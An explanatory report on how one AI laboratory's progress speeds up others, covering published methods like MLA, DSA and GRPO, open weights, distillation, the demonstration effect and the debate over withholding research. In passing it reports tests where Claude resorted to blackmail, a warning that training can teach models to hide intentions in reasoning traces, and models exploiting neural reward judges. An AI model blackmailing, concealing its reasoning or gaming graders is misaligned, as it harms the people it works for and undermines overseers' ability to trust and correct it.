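# Spillovers between AI developers: how one laboratory's progress speeds up the others

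## What spillovers between AI developers are and why they matter for pace

A spillover between AI developers is a gain that one developer gets from another's work without paying its full cost. The developers, usually called laboratories or labs, are the companies and research groups that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China. When one lab makes progress, the others tend to make progress as well. The lab causes some of this on purpose, by publishing research and selling access to its models. The rest happens without its consent, and sometimes without its knowledge, when staff leave for competitors, engineers elsewhere study the product, or files leak. Economists use the word in nearly the same sense. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) applies it to cases in which the benefits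 of one firm's investment in technology reach other firms, often ones that made no equivalent investment.

The claim that one laboratory's progress speeds up the others is a premise in arguments over whether to slow AI down. People in these arguments want to know how a pause, a regulation or a voluntary delay would affect when very capable systems arrive and who builds them. Because laboratories benefit from each other's progress, a measure aimed at one laboratory also changes the speed of others outside its reach, and a measure that binds only the front-runner may change which laboratory leads. Whether a cautious laboratory does any good by slowing down alone depends in part on how strong these spillovers are.

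The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached at a given time, and the overall pace of AI is the speed at which the frontier moves. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer behind it. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it.

### What a rival can copy

Building a model takes compute, algorithms, data and people. Compute is the amount of computation used to train, test or run models, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Algorithms are the methods for structuring the model, training it, and choosing which material to show it and in what order.

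These inputs differ in how easily a second developer can use them too. Chips are what economists call rival goods. A chip running one company's experiment cannot run another's at the same time, so a competitor that wants the same capacity has to buy or rent its own. An algorithm may take its inventor years of failed trials to develop, but it is non-rival: once it is known, any number of developers can use it at once without leaving less for anyone else. Data work the same way once others have them, though a company can keep its own data private. A researcher can work for only one employer at a time, but takes their knowledge to the next job, and colleagues at the old one mostly retain it too.

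Spillovers do less to supply compute than any other input to AI development, and developers differ widely in how much compute they have. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. A developer with few chips can still do well by raising its compute efficiency, which is how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. As a rough model, suppose capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then has to be ten times as efficient to catch up. If both adopt a new technique that doubles their efficiency, the follower is as far behind as before.

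An Epoch AI essay lists three ways for a developer short of compute to become more efficient: invent better methods faster than the leaders do, replicate the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models, for instance by training on their outputs. Replication and training on a rival's outputs are spillovers. According to the essay, replication probably doesn't close much of a tenfold gap, partly because copying runs in both directions. Large laboratories read the academic literature and can study smaller rivals' open models, and researchers move to the well-funded companies as well as away from them. This is a good argument about who wins but a weaker one about pace, because a method that every developer copies speeds up the whole field even if the gaps between developers stay the same.

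A trained model takes many chips to produce but, like an idea, can be copied once it exists. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and for a large model this can occupy a great many chips for months. The trained weights are stored in a file, and some developers publish theirs as open weights, which anyone can run and modify. If a developer keeps its weights secret, a rival can still use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's plain answers and, if the teacher's owner lets users see it, from the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards its answer. Either way, the rival gets part of the benefit of the leader's compute, though it still needs its own chips to train the student and to serve customers.

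### Why knowledge is hard to keep and costly to take

Economists have long studied how hard it is to keep an idea to oneself. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and asked whether a market would produce the right amount of it. Information often costs very little to pass on, and an owner who sells it to one buyer creates a competitor who can reproduce it at almost no cost. An owner who only uses the information still gives part of it away, because others can learn from the product and employees who change firms spread it further. Patents and similar rights help only partly, because it is hard to define the boundary between one piece of information and a similar one. Buyers also face a paradox, because they cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need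 to pay for it.

Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show can withstand high heat. A second inventor who hears of this and tests chemically related metals is using the discovery, even if he never works with the original metal. In AI, the corresponding gain is called the demonstration effect. Rivals benefit from learning that something is possible, even before they learn how it was done.

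Arrow concluded that, because knowledge leaks, a market will probably spend too little on research. Society does best if existing knowledge is free to all, but an inventor who cannot charge for it has less reason to invent. Spillovers therefore affect pace in two opposing ways. They speed up followers, but if they are strong enough they should discourage the leader from paying for the next advance. The sums that leading laboratories now spend suggest that they expect to keep enough of the benefit, at least for long enough to justify the spending.

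In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly information about their new technology reached rivals. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. These figures are averages for American industrial firms forty years ago, and they cover only the time rivals took to get the information. Having a competing product took them considerably longer.

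There is separate evidence on the step from knowing about an innovation to making it. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a survey chapter by Mansfield, describes earlier work in which he and his colleagues collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 per cent of what the original had cost to develop and bring to market, and took about 70 per cent of the time. The costs varied widely, and for roughly one product in seven imitating was no cheaper than inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from long specialised experience that no patent disclosed. The firms' median estimate was that a patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11 per cent.

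*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study that follows citations to scientific papers through the American economy, finds longer delays, with the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology. The difference from the 1985 survey is probably smaller than it looks, because a citation appears only after someone has taken up an idea, worked with it and written up the result, whereas Mansfield's firms reported how soon information spread.

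The kind of know-how that kept those imitators' costs high is tacit knowledge, which people carry with them but nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed. Wang and colleagues consider AI expertise largely tacit, and they add that a firm that hires experts does not automatically absorb what they know.

The standard explanation comes from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). To benefit from outside information, a firm has to recognise its value, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They call this ability absorptive capacity and argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters. Earlier research that they built on had found that firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. A firm therefore has more reason to keep its own researchers when there is much to learn from outside. For this reason, Cohen and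 Levinthal treat spillovers as a possible incentive to do research, whereas Arrow's reasoning suggests they would deter it.

The way follower companies in AI use compute fits this account. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI put much more compute into experiments than into final training runs. If copying the leaders were enough, the two companies could skip most of those experiments. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to start a new training run, which the essay assumes takes about three months, and the leader would keep working during that time.

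Spillovers are hard to measure because a competitor's research gives a firm ideas but also takes away customers. Profits and share prices reflect both effects, so a firm may learn a great deal from a rival and still be worse off for the rival's success. To separate the effects, researchers have to compare companies that work on similar technology but sell to different buyers with companies that compete for the same buyers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, but warns that the figure is not directly comparable with gains in AI. Market value is also a poor guide to how fast a laboratory advances. Competition for customers affects pace too, since a laboratory may hurry when a rival's launch threatens its sales. This pressure is not a spillover, but a leader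 that slowed down would also relieve it.

### The channels

Gains pass between AI developers by several routes, and they differ in what the recipient has to add.

| Channel | What passes | Does the source intend it? | What the recipient must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Methods, results, sometimes working programs | Yes | Researchers able to judge and reproduce the work; data; compute |
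| Open weights | A finished model | Yes | Chips to run and modify it |
| Demonstration effect | The knowledge that something is possible | Only as a by-product of a launch or an announcement | The method itself, and the experiments to find it |
| Outputs of a deployed model | Answers, sometimes reasoning traces, for use in distillation | It intends to serve customers, seldom to teach rivals | Access to the model, a student model, compute for training |
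| Staff moves and conversation | Tacit knowledge | Rarely | A job offer or a contact; a team and compute to act on the advice |
| Shared suppliers | Better chips, tools and services that the leader's orders helped to pay for | Rarely | The money to buy them |
| Theft, breaches and accidents | Weights, code, plans | No | Skill to make sense of the material; chips to use it |

Compute appears in almost every row of the last column. The spillovers differ more in how much research they save the recipient. Open weights can give a recipient a working model the same day, while the demonstration effect only removes doubt about whether the research is worth doing and leaves nearly all of it to be done.

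### Two opposite inferences

People draw opposite conclusions about pace from the same facts. If followers owe most of their improvement to the leader, they slow down when the leader does, because it publishes less, launches less and offers no better model to learn from. The dependence share, σ, is the fraction of its speed that a follower would lose if the leader produced nothing new. If *v* is the follower's present speed and *v*₀ is the speed it would keep without any new work from the leader, then σ = 1 − *v*₀/*v*. A follower with σ = 0.4 would continue at 60 per cent of its present speed.

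If followers already have the published methods, open weights, trained people and chips they need, they lose little when the leader slows, and they soon overtake it. American officials tend to reason this way about China. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, arguing that the Chinese would not pause and might pull ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). About six weeks earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the same fear among American laboratories and policymakers, who could point to Chinese open-weight models that were closing the gap. But the gap would narrow whether Chinese developers could do without American work or were copying it more quickly, so the narrowing does not show which is true.

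The two inferences can both hold for the same follower. If σ is below 1, the follower keeps progressing, but more slowly, and eventually passes a leader that has stopped. If the leader has only slowed, the follower gains on it only while the follower's own reduced speed still exceeds the leader's.

σ is also unlikely to stay constant throughout a slowdown. When a leader stops, its rivals still have some of its earlier work left to use, such as methods they have read about but not tried, or a deployed model they have not finished learning from. They can progress at close to full speed for a while by using this work, and they slow down only as it runs out. A short pause might end before that happens. The developer that paused might also progress faster than usual afterward, using chips, ideas or money that built up in the meantime. This catch-up after a pause would undo part of the delay.

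## Published papers, code and model weights

Published research is the easiest spillover to trace, because a developer that adopts a rival's method often publishes a report describing the tests it ran beforehand. For example, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in May 2024 with its model DeepSeek-V2, and at least four other developers have since used it in their own models.

### What MLA does

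Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they write one token at a time. For each new token, a part of the model called attention draws on the earlier tokens, using two lists of numbers for each. The model compares the first list, the key, with the new token to work out how relevant the earlier one is. The second list, the value, holds the information to pass on. A large model has dozens of layers, each with many attention "heads" that do this in parallel, so there are many lists. Servers keep them all in memory, in the key-value cache, because recomputing them for every new token would take far too long. With a long document, the cache becomes very large, and fetching it from memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

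MLA makes the cache smaller. In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the model multiplies its internal representation of a token, **h**, by a learned matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, **c** = *W*₁**h**. Two more learned matrices turn **c** into the keys, **k** = *W*₂**c**, and values, **v** = *W*₃**c**, for all the heads. Memory only has to hold **c** and a small extra key that records the token's position.

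*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts the key-value cache at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, against 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is roughly 7, 33 and 52 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), while the Alibaba and Meta models use an older way of saving memory, grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Some of the difference comes from the number of layers in each model. Per layer, a common version of GQA stores 2,048 numbers per token, about three and a half times the 576 that MLA stores. The smaller cache lets a company serve more users, or handle longer documents, on the same chips.

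### From DeepSeek's paper to a rival's model

Zhipu AI tested MLA in its own training set-up rather than simply copying it from the published description. *GLM-5* (2026), the company's report on the model of that name, describes a comparison in which MLA did worse than GQA on all four standard tests. MLA scored 33.5 to GQA's 38.5 on a set of programming problems, and 48.9 to GQA's 53.3 on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

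The engineers recovered most of the lost performance by changing their optimiser, the procedure that decides how much to adjust each weight at every training step. It had treated the matrices for all the attention heads as one block, and they split the block so that the weights of different heads could change at different scales. They also altered MLA to suit other chips. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to fit the Nvidia H800, and MLA needs more arithmetic than GQA when the model is generating text. Zhipu reduced that arithmetic by cutting the number of heads by a third and making each one larger. On the four tests, this version was level with GQA on two and about two points behind on the others. Zhipu regards this as a match, and presumably thought the memory saving was worth a small loss.

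A company that had copied the published design without testing it would have had a weaker model and might not have known why. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need their own researchers to use other people's research.

Zhipu adopted a second DeepSeek method at the same time. With MLA alone, a model still compares each new token with every earlier one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) adds a small component that uses little compute to score the earlier tokens, and the model then runs full attention on only a selection of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built DSA on top of MLA and added it to an existing model through continued training.

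Before using DSA in their main model, Zhipu's engineers tested alternatives on an older model with nine billion parameters, replacing half of its attention layers with kinds that need less computation. On a test of finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens, the simplest replacement lowered the score by 30 points and the best one by almost 6. The engineers then tried DSA on another small model. When they had trained only the scoring component and kept the rest of the model frozen, it scored about 8 points below the original at that length. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the gap was 0.35 points.

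For GLM-5 itself, Zhipu used about 20 billion training tokens in the main stage of the conversion, whereas DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion. The two models use similar numbers of parameters for each token, so the token counts are a fair guide to compute, and they suggest that Zhipu used about 2 per cent as much as DeepSeek. That is far below the 65 per cent that Mansfield found for the average imitator. But the figure covers only one stage and leaves out Zhipu's preliminary tests, and DeepSeek may have trained for longer than the conversion needed. Zhipu says that DSA's savings helped it to build a model with 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor GLM-4.5.

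Other developers adopted MLA at very different times. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, records the attention design of 59 model releases from 14 families. Each developer's first use of MLA in the survey is as follows.

| Release | Developer | Model | Months after DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | 0 |
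| September 2024 | OpenBMB, an open-source group | MiniCPM3-4B | 4 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 14 |
| September 2025 | Meituan | LongCat-Flash | 16 |
| February 2026 | Zhipu AI | GLM-5, with DSA | 21 |

These are release dates, and each developer must have made its choice some months earlier, before training began. Even so, in most cases a rival's model came out more than a year after a detailed public description. DSA spread much faster. GLM-5 came out about two months after the DeepSeek-V3.2 report, though DeepSeek had released an experimental version with the same design before that. This is probably partly because Zhipu could add DSA to a model it had already trained, whereas a developer normally has to choose MLA before the main training run starts.

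Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024, is another method that a rival can try on a finished model. It is used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. Developers had usually trained a second model to predict the score, so that they could judge whether an answer was better than expected. GRPO instead has the model under training write a group of answers to the same question, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. For answer *i* with score *r*ᵢ, the quantity that guides training is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and standard deviation both taken over the group. This saves the memory and compute that the second model would have used.

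Some developers that read about MLA did not adopt it, and some adopted it but later dropped it. Mistral and MiniMax have continued to release models with GQA. OpenBMB went back to GQA in its next generation of models, in June 2025. DeepSeek, which invented MLA, moved to a different form of compressed attention in June 2026, four months after Zhipu released GLM-5, which uses MLA. Tan and colleagues find that designs are becoming more varied. Developers also combine methods from several rivals. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Zhipu model from August 2026, uses a form of DeepSeek's sparse attention together with an attention method from Moonshot AI.

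The survey covers only models whose developers have documented their design. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architecture of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company uses MLA or had something similar before DeepSeek did.

### Methods that gain more at larger scale

A developer who tests a method on a small model has to judge whether the gain will hold in a full training run. Some methods help small and large models about equally. A scale-dependent method, also called compute-dependent, saves more as the developer uses more compute, so it can look worthless in a small test.

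*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses compute-equivalent gain to distinguish scale-dependent methods from scale-independent ones. If training with the old method takes *C* FLOP to reach a certain performance and the new one takes *C*′, the gain is *C*/*C*′. This ratio is the same at every quantity of compute for a scale-independent method but changes for a scale-dependent one, and a developer would have to test at several scales to find out how it changes.

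The standard example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of Forethought's figures, reports experiments in which the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 times with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times with 10¹⁷. The paper extrapolates to a gain of about 91 times at the scale on which Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017.

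A paper can be more useful to a developer with more compute, as the same numbers show. Suppose two developers, one with 10¹⁵ FLOP and one with 10¹⁷, read about the transformer on the same day. The smaller developer can now get results that would have taken 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP under the old design, and the larger one can get results that would have taken 2.8 × 10¹⁸. Both developers gain, but the larger one's advantage, measured in compute under the old design, grows from 100 times to more than 450 times.

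In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) tried to measure how much past algorithmic progress depended on compute. He and colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, added well-known improvements to a scaled-down version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. They then measured how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without those improvements. Three methods they had classed as compute-independent together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, a relative of grouped-query attention (GQA), saved almost no compute (a factor of about 1). When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models and memory was not yet a serious constraint, so its value became clear only as models grew.

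Josephson compares the 3.5-fold gain with gains of 10 to 50 times or more for compute-dependent advances such as the transformer, and suggests that these may account for about 99 per cent of the cumulative improvement. His team estimated the larger figures from the literature and did not measure them in its experiment. He acknowledges that the team worked with one small model, judged it only by how well it predicted text, and left out everything after pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. That measure also captures little of the benefit of methods like multi-query attention and MLA, which mainly make the finished model cheaper to run. These methods become more valuable with more users and longer documents, which again favours large companies.

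*On the Origin* reaches a similar conclusion with different evidence. According to Forethought, the paper estimates that algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 was worth a factor of about 21,400 given the actual growth in compute, but only 155 for a developer who had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. The paper also reports that a set of small improvements whose separate gains would multiply to 3.5 gave only 1.3 together. A follower trying to catch up by combining small tricks from the literature should therefore expect to gain less than the separate results suggest.

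Estimates for single methods are uncertain. *On the Origin* estimates a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Forethought cites later work that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and other work that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the gain rising with scale in both cases. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, probably also depend on scale, but it knows of no conclusive measurement.

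Developers with less money can benefit from published research too. Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. He credits methods that include MLA and mixture-of-experts, and says the most important of them work best at scale. DeepSeek had little compute by American standards, but evidently enough to benefit from them. A paper from a large laboratory can also save a small developer the most expensive part of the search for methods, by reporting that a method keeps working at a size the small developer could not afford to test.

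Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson cites, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and so need few very large ones. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, more than most independent researchers can get.

### What open weights add

A paper describes a method, but its reader still has to build the model. Published code removes some of the guesswork, because written descriptions often leave details ambiguous. DeepSeek released an implementation with its report on V3.2 to specify the details "unambiguously". Published weights provide even more, because they contain the result of training.

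The most direct way to use another developer's weights is to train them further. After training its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to further train several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the largest of these scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. Alibaba had already paid for the models' pre-training, and DeepSeek could build on them without Alibaba's agreement or even its knowledge.

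Open weights also let outsiders inspect the architecture, because the files include a configuration that lists details such as the number of layers and the type of attention. Tan and colleagues relied on released configurations for several entries in their inventory. A rival's engineer can read the configuration within an hour of a release, even if the developer has published no paper. Outsiders can learn much less from the weights about the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or the experiments that failed.

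An open model can also serve as a teacher, whose outputs are used to train another model. A company that wants to train on a closed model's outputs must use the owner's service, and the owner can limit use, hide the reasoning trace or close the account. With open weights, the company can run the teacher on its own chips and generate as much text as it can afford. It can also record the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which gives the student model more information than the chosen tokens alone.

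Open models trail the best closed ones, so building on them helps developers catch up more than it helps them advance the frontier. Open models therefore affect the overall pace of progress mostly indirectly, by letting researchers at many companies and universities experiment on a strong model without first paying to train one. The leading developers can then use whatever those researchers publish.

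### How openness has changed

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and competitors including OpenAI built their products on it. In March 2023, OpenAI broke with the practice of publishing technical details. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, training compute or training data, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind also began restricting publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former employees told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad next to GPT-4. A six-month embargo is shorter than the year or more that most developers took to release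 a model with MLA, but it adds to that delay. It could more than double the delay for a method like DSA, which a rival can add to a finished model.

Meta kept its weights open for longer. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", arguing that openness was good for privacy and safety and would bring improvements back to Meta's own models. The company later discussed abandoning an open release of its largest Llama 4 model, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. By April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first and to offer open versions "eventually".

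Chinese developers, by contrast, mostly moved towards publishing their model weights. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and several Chinese companies followed its example. Baidu, previously committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as one reason. Moonshot AI did not disclose the architecture of Kimi k1.5 in January 2025 but published the weights of Kimi K2 six months later. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, but that August Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Ten of the eleven high-performing open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026 came from Chinese companies.

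The leading American laboratories currently withhold most of what they know about building models, while their Chinese followers publish a good deal. Companies change how much they publish too often to forecast whether this will last. When Zhipu learned from DeepSeek, no American laboratory's current work passed between them. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped work tomorrow, Chinese developers could continue to exchange papers and weights. Published papers therefore add less to followers' dependence on the leader than they would have when Google was publishing its best ideas, and any remaining dependence has to come mainly through other channels.

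### The dispute over withholding research

Some people who want AI to advance more slowly want researchers to publish far less. They argue that most progress in AI, as in technology generally, has come from people giving their insights away, with the transformer as the obvious example. They also think that penalizing researchers for sharing new methods with each other would slow AI more than any other available measure, and that a laboratory does some good just by keeping its discoveries to itself.

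Forethought is sceptical of *AI 2040*, a proposal under which governments would slow algorithmic research while the largest training runs grew from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. It doubts that limits on algorithmic progress can work while compute keeps growing, because if a method's advantage increases with scale, the method also becomes easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, a researcher who built a poor version today might get a 100-fold gain over an LSTM instead of a 1,000-fold one, but could hardly overlook it. Larger training runs would also let researchers discover methods that make no difference at smaller scales.

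One draft international agreement would restrict training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research, on the expectation that the compute needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of three every year. If much of the past decline depended on ever larger training runs, a cap on compute would itself slow further decline, making limits on research less necessary.

Forethought's argument is stronger for some followers than for others. To rediscover a scale-dependent method, a developer needs enough compute to see its benefits. If OpenAI didn't publish a useful idea, Google would probably rediscover it before long. A company with a tenth of the compute might take much longer, so secrecy among leading developers should hold back followers with less compute more than close rivals. The argument also assumes that future progress will resemble past progress in pre-training, and Forethought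 is unsure that it will.

Secrecy also leads laboratories to repeat each other's experiments, which wastes chips and researchers' time. Someone who wants capabilities to advance slowly would welcome this waste in capabilities research, but in safety research it is a loss. Two teams may solve the same problem while another gets no attention, and a laboratory that never learns of a rival's safety method may release a more capable model without it.

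Critics of keeping safety research private suspect that companies do so partly for commercial reasons. A company might withhold a finding that would embarrass it or invite regulation, or keep a method to itself so that it can advertise the safest product. In a 2025 study of self-driving car makers, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies kept crash data private partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Publishing can also bring bad press. When Anthropic reported tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, some news stories treated this as a fault of Claude in particular, although Anthropic had found the behaviour only by testing for it.

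It is hard to know how much safety work the laboratories leave unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Most of it may have gone unpublished simply because writing a paper takes weeks and many results are minor. The laboratories have also published safety research that brought them little commercial benefit, such as OpenAI's warning that training can teach a model to hide its intentions in its reasoning trace.

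The main reply to the critics is that safety papers can also speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began as a way to make models do what their users want. It then made chatbots good enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more capable models. Researchers still disagree about whether publishing it did more good than harm. Work on scalable oversight, the supervision of models on tasks that people cannot easily check, raises the same difficulty, because better ways to judge answers also help train models to give better ones. Detailed accounts of how to defeat a model's safeguards are also risky to publish, because anyone can follow them.

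For work of this kind, laboratories could share results with each other but not with the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, has arranged an agreement among its members to exchange information about risks. Sharing in this way reduces the embarrassment and the danger of misuse, but it leaves out academics and developers that are not members. The full text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies must share or what happens if they do not.

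## What a release reveals by showing that something works

Zhipu could adopt DeepSeek's attention methods because DeepSeek had published them. But even when a laboratory keeps its methods secret, its rivals learn from a release that what the model does is possible. Epoch AI compares this demonstration effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

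### From a rival's launch to a research project

When one laboratory shows that an approach works, the others have less reason to doubt it. This matters because laboratories have more ideas than chips to test them on, and most ideas fail. Suppose a project would cost $20 million and bring in $100 million if it worked. At a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected return is $10 million, and a manager should turn the project down. If a rival then launches a product using the same approach, the chance might rise to 80 per cent. The project's product is probably worth less with a competitor already on the market, but even at half the value the expected return is $40 million, which is enough to justify going ahead.

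A demonstration can also narrow the search for a method. In 2022 OpenAI released a version of GPT-3 that could insert text into the middle of a document, although GPT models write only from left to right. From the feature alone, an outsider could guess that OpenAI had taken ordinary documents, moved a paragraph from the middle of each to the end, marked the gap, and trained the model on the results. A model trained this way still writes from left to right, but the text it writes last belongs in the gap. OpenAI's researchers later published much the same technique.

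Once managers believe in a project, they move staff and compute to it. For an idea that many researchers have already tried on a small scale, this shift in resources probably matters more than any hint about the method. A demonstration also helps more when the method is easy to guess. Knowing that someone has succeeded may be most of what a rival needs if there is an obvious way to attempt the task, but if success took an unexpected trick, the rival has a reason to look for it and little help in finding it.

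### What outsiders can infer from a product

Customers can measure how fast a model writes, which hints at its size. To produce each token, a server must read the model's active weights from memory, so a smaller model usually writes faster on the same chips. Epoch AI uses this to guess that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models they derive from. The guess is rough because a company can also speed up a large model by using better chips or serving fewer customers at once.

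Price is a weaker clue because outsiders seldom know the profit margin. If the company isn't selling at a loss, the price only sets an upper limit on the computing cost of each token. Bills can be more informative. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it charged for the reasoning tokens but did not show them (Simon Willison, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Customers could still work out from the bill how much the model had written before it answered.

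Benchmark scores indicate where a new method helps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. But human judges did not prefer the preview version of o1 on some ordinary writing tasks. A rival could reasonably infer that OpenAI had trained o1 on problems whose answers a computer can check.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, sometimes describe the training in passing. In the card for o1, OpenAI (2024) states that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. A rival can learn from that one sentence which of several possible methods to try.

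A release reveals far less than the model's design. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of some commercial models through ordinary queries, but their method does not work on earlier layers. A developer can also offer a model only to selected customers, though it usually still announces the model's scores.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed about reasoning models

Reasoning models are the main recent example of the demonstration effect in AI. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, a little over four months later.

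| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases a preview version |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of its own reasoning model online |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1; DeepSeek releases V3, whose base model R1 uses |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and a report on its training |

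OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to make better use of its reasoning trace. It included charts in which o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly, both with more training compute and with more time to think before answering. The charts saved competitors a lot of the compute they would otherwise have needed to learn whether the gains continued. OpenAI also published several complete traces from the preview model, so anyone could see what good reasoning text looked like. According to the announcement, o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck.

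OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the way it graded answers. It also hid the raw reasoning traces from customers and showed them a summary instead. Its reasons included "competitive advantage" and the hope of monitoring the traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user.

Rivals learned from o1 how much a model could gain from training on its own reasoning. Hidden reasoning itself predated o1. As *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* points out, Anthropic's chatbot was already writing some text that users could not see, though OpenAI took the idea much further.

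DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the method, the rewards and many of the settings. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answer with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning in the proper place. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges' weaknesses.

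The first version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and its reasoning grew longer although DeepSeek did not reward length. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added more rounds of training. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

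Other groups still had work to do because DeepSeek had not released its training data. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as hoping that outside groups could together "decipher the secrets of R1".

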